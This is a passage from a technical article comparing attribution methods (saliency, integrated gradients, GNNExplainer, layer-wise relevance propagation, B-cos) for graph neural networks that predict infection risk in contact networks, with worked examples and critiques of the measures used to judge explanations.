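| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.234, if the network adds up its inputs | How much of the output the calculation drew from this contact |

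### Saliency

Saliency is the derivative of the model's output with respect to one of its inputs. For the first contact it is

∂p/∂x₁ = 0.5(1 − 0.5x₂)(1 − 0.5x₃)(1 − 0.5x₄) = 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625.

One backward pass through the neural network gives this number for every input. Some versions square it, which keeps the ranking by absolute value but loses the sign.

If the other three contacts stay as they are, the risk is linear in x₁, so the derivative is exactly how much curing the first contact would lower the risk (from 0.9375 to 0.875). The effect is small because the other three would probably infect the person anyway. Curing all four would lower the risk by 0.9375, but their saliency scores add up to only 0.25.

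Each further infected contact halves the scores, so saliency fades as infection becomes certain:

| Infected contacts | Risk | Saliency of each | Derivative of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat this fading as a defect. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. For epidemics, whether fading is a defect depends on what the scores are used for. A score of 0.0625 is right for someone who can vaccinate only one of the four contacts, because doing so would hardly help, but four such scores would mislead someone who wants to know why the person's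 risk is 94%.

The last column of the table shows that the fading also depends on which output we differentiate. Many classifiers compute a raw score, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert it to a probability. The derivative of the log-odds levels off at 1 instead of vanishing. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) found that comparisons between explanations can change depending on whether the raw score or the probability is used, and recommends reporting this choice.

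Healthy contacts also receive saliency. A healthy fifth contact would score 0.5 × 0.5⁴ = 0.031, half the score of an infected one. The person's risk would rise by this amount if the fifth contact caught the disease. If all of a person's contacts are healthy, each scores 0.5. A high saliency score therefore does not mean that a contact is infected or that they infected anyone.

Another problem is that people in the training records are either infected or not, so the records don't determine what the GNN predicts for a state of 0.9. A GNN that had learned 1 − 0.5^(x₁+x₂+x₃+x₄) would make the same prediction as ours for every combination of infected and uninfected contacts. But its saliency would be 0.043 per contact instead of 0.0625, so it would no longer equal the effect of curing someone.

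### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for fading. The method compares the actual input x with a baseline x′, which represents the absence of any signal. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the derivative along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα.

Here f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. If the baseline is a population in which everybody is healthy, all four contacts have state α at each point on the line. The derivative for the first contact is then 0.5(1 − 0.5α)³, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0625 at the end. Its average is

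∫₀¹ 0.5(1 − 0.5α)³ dα = (1 − 0.5⁴)/4 = 0.234.

In practice, software averages the derivative at evenly spaced points. At α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the derivatives are 0.335, 0.211, 0.122 and 0.0625, and their average of 0.183 is too low. Twenty points give an average of 0.224. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral.

They also give a way to check it, because the exact scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the example, the four scores of 0.234 add up to 0.9375, the whole risk. With eight infected contacts, each still gets 0.125, compared with a saliency of 0.004. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes integrated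 gradients as well suited to predictions that several nodes produce together.

Completeness alone does not determine the scores. If we switched the contacts from healthy to infected one at a time, their scores would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, which also add up to 0.9375. The first contact would get eight times as much credit as the last only because we switched it first. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives interchangeable inputs the same score.

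Suppose each contact transmits with probability 0.5, at a random moment in the day. If the first contact transmits at time α, the chance that none of the others has done so yet is (1 − 0.5α)³. For this infection rule, the integral above is therefore the probability that the first contact infects the person. The same argument works when contacts have different transmission probabilities. A simulator that logs one source per infection, picked at random when several transmissions succeed on the same day, would log each of the four contacts 23.4% of the time.

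This matches the question of who caused the infection well, but only as a probability. In any single outbreak, the log records one contact as the source, and the GNN receives no information about which one.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the prediction is close to zero and the input contains no signal, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular networks, justifies its all-zero baseline because all its networks predict no pattern for that input. An all-healthy population meets both conditions.

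An all-zero baseline does not always mean that every node is healthy, however. If the modeller encodes infected as 1 and healthy as −1, zero is halfway between them. The risk at that baseline is already 0.684, so each of the four contacts gets only 0.063 of credit. If each node has three inputs, for susceptible, infected and recovered, a node with three zeros is in none of these states, and the GNN's training data contains no such node.

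The baseline can also be chosen deliberately to represent a population where 10% are infected, by setting every contact to 0.1. Each infected contact then gets a score of 0.188. These scores measure how each contact changes this person's risk compared with someone in average surroundings, so a healthy contact gets a negative score. If the output is log-odds, the all-healthy baseline doesn't work, because a risk of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity. A trained GNN would give a finite value at that baseline, but the scores would depend on how close to zero its predicted risk was.

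In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) call the choice of baseline an open problem. They also object to the straight-line path from baseline to input, because graphs are discrete. Their method uses a distant node as the baseline and follows the shortest paths from it to the node being explained. At each step, it multiplies the change in the nodes' features by the derivative. It did better than ordinary integrated gradients in most of their tests, but it seems a poor fit for epidemics. If infection states are the only features, they don't change along a chain of infected people, so the chain would get no credit.

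### Scoring an edge that has no features

Contact data often record only who met whom, so the edges have no input features of their own. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) pointed out in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* that derivatives and relevance then can't be computed for an edge directly. They suggested adding up the relevance that crosses the edge in each round of message passing.

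A more common solution is to add edge weights as an input. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives every edge a weight of 1 and takes the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. For integrated gradients, the weights can run from 0 to 1. In the example, the risk becomes 1 − ∏(1 − 0.5wⱼxⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight of the edge to contact j. The edges to the four infected contacts then get the same scores as the contacts did, 0.0625 for saliency and 0.234 for integrated gradients. The edge to a healthy fifth contact has a saliency of zero because its weight doesn't affect the risk, whereas node saliency gives that contact credit.

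The scores also depend on what else counts as an input. *WOMBAT* moves node and edge features away from zero together. If we do the same with the states and edge weights here, eight inputs share the 0.9375, and each contact's score drops from 0.234 to 0.117 even though the model and the disease are the same.

Di Mauro and colleagues show that lowering an edge's weight can mean two different things. One is to take the edge out of the network, so that the GNN recalculates degrees and averages without it. The other is to leave the edge in place but silence its message. Consider a GNN that averages over four contacts, two of them infected, so that the average is 1/2:

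| Edge removed | Average after taking it out | Average after silencing it |
|---|---|---|
| To an infected contact | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| To a healthy contact | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Removing the edge to a healthy contact raises the average, so that contact seems to protect the person, even though a healthy contact has no effect in the infection process. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two kinds of removal always give the same result for GNNs that sum the messages from a node's neighbours without weighting them by degree or attention. These GNNs are also the best able to learn the infection rule, which is a good reason to prefer them for contagion.

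### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, argued that derivatives are unsuitable for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent. Their method searches for a small part of the network that is enough to produce the prediction. They define the best part G_S as the one with the highest mutual information with the prediction Y,

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S),

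where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term does not depend on G_S, so the task is to find the part that leaves the model least uncertain. Trying every part is impossible in all but tiny networks, so GNNExplainer learns a mask:

1. It takes the part of the network that can affect the prediction, and gives every edge a weight m between 0 and 1, starting at random values near 0.5.
2. It multiplies the edges by their weights, runs the trained GNN and calculates a loss.
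3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this 100 to 300 times.
4. It discards edges with low weights and keeps the connected piece that contains the node in question.

In the usual implementation, the loss is

−ln P(class | masked network) + a Σ m + b H(m).

The first term is small if the GNN still predicts the class we want to explain from the masked network. The size penalty a increases the loss for every edge kept. The entropy penalty b is the weight on H(m), the average of −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) over the edges. This expression is largest at m = 0.5, so the penalty pushes the edge weights towards 0 or 1.

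A second mask has one entry per feature, shared by all nodes. If infection status is the only feature, this mask can show that infection status matters, but not which nodes' status matters. To test a feature, GNNExplainer replaces it with values drawn at random from the data, since setting it to zero could leave an important feature almost unchanged if its value was already close to zero.

To apply the edge mask to the four contacts, we can set the size penalty to 0.2 and leave out the entropy term. For whole edges the loss is as follows:

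| Edges kept | Risk | −ln p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.134 | 0.734 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.065 | 0.865 |

The best explanation keeps two of the four contacts' edges. All six possible pairs have the same loss, so the choice of pair is arbitrary. Equal weights on all four edges do worse. Their lowest loss is 0.753, at a weight of 0.64 each, and from there any small difference between the weights tends to grow until only two edges are left. The random starting values therefore determine which contacts get the credit. In experiments by Di Mauro and colleagues on real and synthetic graphs, restarts of GNNExplainer often produced different explanations.

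The number of edges in the explanation depends on the chosen size penalty, so it isn't a fact about the epidemic either. The best explanation keeps all four edges when the penalty is below 0.069, three up to 0.154, two up to 0.405, and one above that. Ying and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005, which would keep all four here, and then applied a threshold to get explanations of a chosen size. For their synthetic networks, they used the size of the correct explanation, which nobody knows for a real outbreak.

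The scores also depend on when the search stops and on the entropy penalty. At the start, raising any of the four weights lowers the loss, so a search that stops early gives all four contacts similar scores slightly above 0.5. He et al. showed that the entropy penalty then speeds up whatever movement has begun. An entropy penalty of 1, a standard setting, can push all four weights to 1 in this example, even though keeping two edges gives a lower loss.

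He and colleagues also proved that the best weight for an edge is 1 if raising the weight always makes the class more likely, and 0 if raising it always makes the class less likely. GNNExplainer's scores therefore depend largely on the sign of the derivative rather than its size. They trained a GNN to predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node, then compared GNNExplainer's scores with a simple rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive derivative and 0 to the rest. The cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This result weakens Ying and colleagues' case against derivatives, as does He and colleagues' observation that saliency often beats more sophisticated methods.

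For epidemics, GNNExplainer's result also depends on which class it has to explain. Suppose a person has one infected contact, who transmits with probability 0.3. The predicted class is "healthy", since that is the more likely outcome. Removing the infected contact makes "healthy" even more likely, so the best explanation contains no edges. To find the source of the 30% risk, we have to explain "infected" instead. This is the kind of switch that He and colleagues recommend for finding evidence against a prediction.

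### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a common version, an input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ

from the units j in the next layer, where zᵢⱼ is the input's value times the weight of its connection to j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a GNN adds up the four infected contacts and then converts the total into a risk, the addition splits the relevance equally. Each contact gets 0.234, provided that no relevance goes to the constants in the network, known as biases. In trained networks some usually does.

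The scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depend on how the network performs the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with the same output for every input, and LRP assigned different scores to their inputs. Derivatives and integrated gradients depend only on how the output varies with the input, so they are the same for both networks.

If we multiply saliency by the input, all these methods except GNNExplainer give the same scores when the model is a single linear layer. The infection rule is close to linear when transmission probabilities are small. With four infected contacts and a transmission probability of 0.04, which Murphy and colleagues used in their simulations, saliency is 0.035 per contact and integrated gradients gives 0.038. The choice between saliency and integrated gradients matters much more when several contacts are each likely to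 transmit.

### Contacts in a chain

The disease can reach the same person through any of the four contacts. The methods differ in another way when it has to cross several edges in a row. In the five-person network from the beginning, H has an edge to everyone else, and A and B also share an edge. If A is infected and T = 0.4, C catches the disease with probability 0.198. The table shows the methods' results for a model that has learned this probability exactly. GNNExplainer explains the class "infected", again with a size penalty of 0.2.

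| Edge | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H–C | 0.198 | 0.095 | kept |
| A–H | 0.134 | 0.074 | kept |
| A–B | 0.038 | 0.015 | dropped |
| B–H | 0.038 | 0.015 | dropped |

Saliency again equals the effect of removing each edge. This time the scores add up to 0.41, more than twice C's risk, because both edges of a route get full credit for the risk it carries. Integrated gradients divides the credit so that the scores add up to C's risk, 0.198. H–C gets less than half of this total, even though C cannot catch the disease without that edge. In a chain of ten edges with no alternative route, each edge would get a tenth of the risk, though blocking any one would prevent the infection.

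This matters for edges that connect communities. Such an edge may be the only way into a group, and integrated gradients would understate how much closing it could reduce the risk for people further along the chain. GNNExplainer keeps the direct route and drops the detour through B, which accounts for a fifth of C's risk. It would keep the detour if the size penalty were below about 0.108.

### The infection experiment of 2019

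Baldassarre and Azizpour used an infection as their test case in what they believed was the first study to focus on explaining GNNs. Each person in their artificial networks was sick or healthy, and immune or not. Each directed edge was virtual, like an online friendship, or not. In one step, a sick person infected everyone they had a non-virtual edge to, except those who were immune. People and edges also had irrelevant features, which a good explanation should ignore.

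They trained a GNN with one round of message passing on 100,000 networks of up to 30 people, and had it predict everyone's state after the step. They then compared explanations from sensitivity analysis, guided backpropagation and LRP. Sensitivity analysis is saliency with the derivatives squared, although their detailed results kept the signs. Guided backpropagation also uses derivatives, but sets negative ones to zero on the way back through the network.

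In one case, a healthy person, node 2, caught the disease from node 1. The three methods gave different accounts:

- Sensitivity analysis put high importance on node 2 itself, because the output would be higher if node 2 had been sick already.
- Guided backpropagation identified node 1 as the source but gave the edge between them very little importance.
- LRP gave positive scores to node 1's sickness and to the edge for not being virtual, and a negative score to node 2 for having been healthy.

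Baldassarre and Azizpour found the LRP explanation the most natural, and it is also the closest to the rule. The sensitivity analysis result may still be accurate about the model. Under the rule, node 2 ends up sick whether or not it was sick before, but the network's raw score can still rise. An explanation that reflects this rise is faithful to the model but wrong about the process.

Guided backpropagation failed more clearly on an immune person with a sick neighbour. The person stayed healthy because of the immunity, which the other two methods identified. Guided backpropagation discarded the negative derivative for immunity, so it highlighted the sick neighbour instead.

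When a person had two sick neighbours, the explanation depended on how the GNN combined messages. In a GNN that took the maximum, all three methods found only one of the two. The maximum passes on a single value, so derivatives and relevance go back only to the neighbour that supplied it. Removing that neighbour would not change the prediction, because the other would take its place. In a GNN that used a sum, the explanations included both neighbours. But that GNN made mistakes in some unusual cases. For example, when an immune person was surrounded by sick neighbours, many small contributions added up to a false prediction of infection.

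Baldassarre and Azizpour suggested passing relevance back through a maximum to every neighbour that would have produced a similar prediction on its own. This would find both sources.

The study is better evidence of how these methods can go wrong than of how often they do, because it relies on visual inspection of individual cases and does not score explanations across the test networks. Its infection rule is also deterministic and lasts only one step, so the study cannot test whether explainers find hubs, clustering or communities.

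## How is faithfulness to the model measured, and what do the measures miss?

Explainers can disagree even about a GNN that has learned the infection rule exactly, so researchers need a way to test the explainers' scores. They usually change the input and see how the prediction responds.

### Four common measures

Let p(G) be the probability that the GNN gives to the class we want to explain when its input is the network G. Let S be the explanation, meaning the edges or nodes with the highest scores. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, define two kinds of fidelity, each averaged over many predictions:

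Fidelity⁺ = average of |p(G) − p(G without S)|

Fidelity⁻ = average of |p(G) − p(S alone)|

Fidelity⁺ measures necessity. It is high if the prediction changes a lot when we remove the explanation. Fidelity⁻ measures sufficiency, and it is low if the explanation alone gives nearly the same prediction. For the person with four infected contacts who each transmit with probability 0.5, and a GNN that has learned this rule, the results are:

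| Explanation | Fidelity⁺ (high is good) | Fidelity⁻ (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| One infected contact | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| Two infected contacts | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| All four | 0.9375 | 0 |

Larger explanations do better on both measures, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same size. Necessity is also low whenever causes can replace each other, as the infected contacts can here. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) raises a different weakness of sufficiency, which is that explanations chosen only because they preserve the prediction can be counter-intuitive. For example, if the GNN predicts that someone will stay healthy, the edge to any healthy contact preserves that prediction.

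Stability measures how much the scores change when they should stay the same, for example when we run the explainer again. If edge e gets a score of mₑ in one run and mₑ′ in the next, a simple measure is the average of |mₑ − mₑ′| over all edges. GNNExplainer may keep any two of the four contacts, so the average difference between two runs is 0.5 if it picks the pair at random. Every pair has the same fidelity, so fidelity does not detect this variation. Stability does not establish faithfulness either, because an explainer that always picked the largest hub would be perfectly stable whatever the GNN did.

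The fourth measure is agreement with a planted answer, such as a house-shaped motif that determines the label. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both the explanation and the answer by the number in either. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random edge from the answer scores higher than a random edge outside it. When the answer is small, AUC can be high even if the top-ranked edges are all wrong. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, six of them in the house, and an explainer ranks 20 wrong edges above those six. The AUC is 0.98, but the Jaccard index for the top six edges is zero.

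*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found a similar gap in practice. GNNExplainer had an average AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 for the nodes of planted houses, but its precision-recall AUC, which depends on how many high-scoring edges are correct, was only 0.51 to 0.69. When the GNN received only the final explanation, its prediction changed in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the explainer.

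Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another, so calling an explanation faithful means little without saying which measure was used.

### When removing an edge creates a strange network

Suppose everyone in the training data has exactly four contacts. A GNN might then learn to predict a person's risk as

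1 − 0.5ⁿ + 0.3(4 − k), capped at 1,

where n is the number of infected contacts and k is the number of all contacts. The last term is always zero in training, so nothing in the data would correct it. For a person with one infected and three healthy contacts, the GNN correctly predicts a risk of 0.5. But testing single edges as explanations gives these results:

| Edge tested | Risk without it | Fidelity⁺ | Risk with it alone | Fidelity⁻ |
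|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the infected contact | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| To a healthy contact | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The healthy contact scores better on both measures, although it has no effect in the infection process and the GNN's predictions for real inputs depend only on n. The measures reflect how the GNN's predictions change when a person has the wrong number of contacts. This is known as the out-of-distribution problem.

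Contact networks with varied degrees are less vulnerable to the loss of a single edge. For these networks, Fidelity⁻ is the greater concern because it tests the GNN on the explanation alone, and an explanation of six edges is very different from the network of thousands of edges that the GNN was trained on.

Amara and colleagues found signs of the problem in graph classification. On one synthetic dataset, randomly chosen edges had the best sufficiency score of all the explanations compared. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a deliberately wrong explanation that reversed the true importance of every edge scored best. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still uses both kinds of fidelity, but only to compare explainers under the same perturbations.

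Silencing an edge's message while leaving the edge in place would solve the problem in the example, because k would stay at 4. But the choice between deleting and silencing edges affects how explainers compare. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of integrated gradients, one that deletes edges and one that silences them, and tested both versions with each removal method. For GNNs that weight messages by degree or attention, the removal method affected the comparison in 10 of 11 cases. In nine, each version did better when the test removed edges the same way it did. An explainer can therefore outscore another because its removal method matches the test's.

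With epidemic data, another option is to change people's states and leave the network unchanged. Marking an infected contact as healthy usually gives an input that could occur in training, but it can also produce impossible combinations. For example, if the outbreak in the five-person network started with A and has reached C, H must have been infected.

### Retraining, random removal and noise

Amara and colleagues' remedy is to let the GNN get used to the altered networks. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, removes the top-scoring 10% of edges from every training and test network, fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced training networks, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test networks. It repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%. The score is

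GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy after removing a share t of the edges.

On synthetic networks containing house or grid motifs, Amara and colleagues found that removing irrelevant edges before relevant ones reduced the GNN's accuracy, and that fine-tuning the GNN eliminated this misleading drop. Fine-tuning requires nine rounds of training for each explainer and dataset, however, and they do not propose it for routine use.

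GInX-Eval's fine-tuning also changes the model under study. Suppose A and B always fall ill together, and a GNN relies only on A's state to predict whether H will be infected. Without the edge from A to H, the original GNN would fail, but after fine-tuning it could use B instead and be just as accurate. GInX-Eval would then rate the edge as unimportant, although the original GNN depended on it. It measures whether the remaining edges contain enough information for some GNN to predict well, not which edges the original GNN used.

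Integrated gradients and several other explainers did worse than random edge choices, while GNNExplainer did about as well as random choices. But on every dataset with known true edges except one, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the true ones. These results are therefore weak evidence against any of the explainers.

Robust fidelity, a measure from Zheng and colleagues, avoids retraining. It removes a random selection of the edges inside the explanation, or of those outside it, rather than all of them, and averages the change in the prediction over many draws. This keeps the altered networks closer to the originals. But every explanation needs many predictions, someone has to choose how many edges to remove, and removing fewer edges produces a weaker signal. The measure would not help in the example where everyone has four contacts, because removing even one edge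 creates a network unlike any the GNN was trained on.

Masks that weaken messages cause a further problem. A mask value of 0.5 halves a message's length, and the loss builds up from layer to layer. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, showed that this happens even when the mask marks exactly the right edges. They replace each message m with

√ρ m + √(1 − ρ) ε,

where ρ is the mask value and ε is a random vector as long as m. This destroys information but keeps the expected squared length the same. With correct explanations on two molecular datasets, the change reduced the distortion of the GNN's representations by 71% on average, and the loss of support for the original prediction by 79%.

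In Luo and colleagues' results, noise kept the GNN closer to its normal behaviour, but random explanations benefited from it as much as correct ones. The loss of support was 0.02 for correct explanations and 0.04 for random ones on one dataset, and 0.14 and 0.13 on the other. The size of the prediction change therefore hardly separated correct explanations from random ones.

### Why a planted motif may be the wrong standard

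Comparing an explanation with a planted structure avoids these perturbations, but the GNN may rely on only part of that structure, such as the triangle in a house-shaped motif. An explainer that highlights only the triangle is then faithful to the model but scores lower for missing the rest. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer challenged the use of planted structures in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021).

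*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* measured the entropy of a GNN's predictions when it received different parts of a network containing a planted house motif. For nodes at the shoulders of the house, entropy was 0.96 with the house alone and 0.93 with the full neighbourhood. For the top node, it was 1.25 with the node alone and 1.21 with the whole house, so the rest of the house barely reduced the uncertainty. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) tested directly whether a GNN could distinguish the planted house from other motifs that shared some of its features. The GNN classified a large portion of those motifs as houses.

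As one remedy, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* recommends searching for the smallest motif that gives the trained GNN the right prediction with little uncertainty, and using that motif as the standard for judging explanations. This standard is specific to one GNN, so the search has to be repeated for every new model.

Another remedy is to design a task that can't be solved with only part of the relevant information. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, built a dataset of molecules that each contain a ring with two halogen atoms. The label combines the type of halogen, which is visible only in the node features, with the atoms' positions on the ring, which are visible only in the structure. Knowing only the type or only the positions narrows the nine classes to three.

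Testing faithfulness against the log of who infected whom in a simulated epidemic has the same weakness, because a GNN can predict infections without using their true sources.

The ranking of explainers by agreement score also changes from one dataset to another. Across Luo and colleagues' eight datasets, the AUC of saliency ranged from 0.34, which is worse than random, to 0.85, while that of GNNExplainer stayed between 0.58 and 0.67. Groß and colleagues found integrated gradients clearly better than GNNExplainer on two datasets and about equal on a third. Comparisons of explainers therefore have to vary the GNN and the data too. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Santin and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 explainers across eight GNN designs and six datasets.

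### Explanations that pass the tests and explain nothing

The clearest failures come from self-explainable GNNs, in which one part selects a piece of the network and another part predicts from that piece. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Each network contains many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the task is to say whether there are more blue nodes than red. The selecting part counts the red and blue nodes, then passes on the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node if not, so the predicting part only has to read that node's colour.

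The model always predicts correctly, but the official explanation is a single green or violet node that is irrelevant to the task. When the answer is "not more blue", the green node alone gives the same prediction, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient.

Azzolin and colleagues trained three designs to give explanations of this kind on four datasets. They then counted how often each measure rejected them. A good measure should reject nearly all, but the results varied widely between datasets and designs:

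| Dataset | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ | Robust fidelity⁻ | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

The last column is their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original network, and records the largest change in the prediction. In the coloured example, adding back only blue nodes to a green explanation would make the selecting part switch to violet, provided the violet node is also there. The test samples a limited number of these networks, and it rejected a larger share of explanations when it sampled more. It can raise false alarms, because some of the networks it creates may be strange enough to change the prediction on their own. It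 also can't detect when an explanation includes useless edges alongside the right ones.

Such explanations can arise without deliberate manipulation. After ordinary training, one design classified 87% of the digits correctly while often highlighting background pixels, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. These results show that an explanation can score high on sufficiency and still be plainly wrong about the model, but they do not transfer directly to saliency or GNNExplainer, which explain an already trained GNN from outside.

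Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, that a self-explainable GNN often produced a different explanation when given its own explanation as input. Applying the explanation as a mask changes the messages around each edge, which the GNN uses to calculate that edge's score. The scores that changed were mostly for edges outside the structure planted as the correct explanation.

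Tai and colleagues therefore lower an edge's score in proportion to how much it changes on the second pass. This raised the AUC in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and added only 4% to 6% to the computing time. Its effect on fidelity was mixed, so part of the AUC gain may reflect closer agreement with the planted answer rather than greater faithfulness.

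### What an untrained GNN already finds

A basic sanity check is to replace a GNN's trained weights with random ones and run the explainer again. If the scores hardly change, they cannot be evidence of what the GNN learned.

Saliency can be highest for a hub even when the GNN is untrained. One example is a GNN with two rounds of message passing, in which each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own and multiplies the total by a random weight. In the five-person network, the saliency of each person's input for the sum of all five predictions is proportional to the number of two-step walks that start from that person, counting staying put as a step. There are 15 such walks from H, the hub, 11 each from A and B, and 7 each from C and D.

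The explainer's ranking of the spreaders also matches their order by how many people an outbreak from each one infects at T = 0.4, even though the GNN was never trained on epidemic data. The ranking reflects structure already present in the network over which the GNN passes messages.

Passing the check rules out only this kind of failure, so scores that change after training may still be wrong. If the trained GNN relies on hubs, the scores may happen to be right even when training doesn't change them.

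### What no complete set of scores can show

Some failures have nothing to do with the quality of an explainer. Consider a person with two infected contacts and three possible infection rules, where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for an infected contact and 0 for a healthy one. Under all three rules the risk is 0.8 when both contacts are infected and zero when neither is:

| Rule the GNN has learned | Integrated gradients, each contact | Effect of curing one contact |
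|---|---|---|
| Risks add up: 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both contacts needed: 0.8x₁x₂ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Either contact is enough: 0.8(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) | 0.4 | 0 |

Any method that treats the interchangeable contacts alike and whose scores add up to the change in risk must give each of those contacts a score of 0.4. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether curing one contact would remove all of the risk, half of it or none.

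*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a much more general result. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up as above, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the two models' scores added together. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a model would respond to a changed input.

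Scores can still be informative, because the theorems describe only what can happen when we know nothing else about the model. If we knew that a GNN followed the first rule in the table, we could work out the effect of a cure from the scores. We can also test the effect on the model's prediction directly by changing the input and running the model again, which takes one extra prediction for a single contact.

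### Testing whether explanations generalise

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge explanations by whether they improve a GNN's accuracy on unfamiliar data. They train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes outside the explanation, then test it on networks that differ from the training set, for example in size. The score is the percentage improvement in accuracy over a GNN trained without the penalty. They reason that true causes should keep predicting the outcome when accidental correlations change.

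Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. In their main results, guidance from the correct explanations improved accuracy in every case, by 0.01% to 10.6%. But they report the best result among several test sets, which makes the gains look larger. On the molecular dataset they show in detail, most explainers helped less than the correct explanations did. On a dataset of triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because the procedure reduced their explanations to a three-node path that matched every node, leaving nothing to penalise.

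This score is meant to measure whether an explanation is correct about the process. If a GNN relies on an accidental correlation, a faithful explanation of it should score badly. The score is therefore useful alongside fidelity, but a low score doesn't show whether the error comes from the explainer or the original GNN.

### Models built to be explainable

Another approach is to build a GNN whose calculation can be broken down exactly. Groß and colleagues replace the usual layers with B-cos transforms, which calculate

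‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|ᴮ · sign(cos(x, w)),

where x is the input, w is a weight vector of length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely their directions match. With B above 1, the output is large only if they match well. If nodes also add up their neighbours' messages, the whole GNN's output equals a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the input. Each node's share of that sum is its contribution.

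The table compares these contributions with explanations of an ordinary GNN that also uses sums. It shows the Jaccard index for agreement with the planted answer:

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| House or cycle motifs | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Molecules with two halogens | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

The comparison uses two different models, so B-cos may score higher partly because its GNN relies more on the planted answer. B-cos reduced accuracy on two other molecular datasets, where the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73, but raised the score for digits from 0.86 to 0.93.

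The need for sums is no obstacle for contagion, but a node whose inputs are all zero always gets a contribution of zero, so it matters how healthy people are coded. The weights also depend on the input, so curing one contact changes the weights of the others. A contact's contribution is therefore exact for the calculation the model made, but it may differ from the effect of removing that contact. Groß and colleagues treat faithfulness as guaranteed by the design and leave tests of it on realistic inputs to future work.

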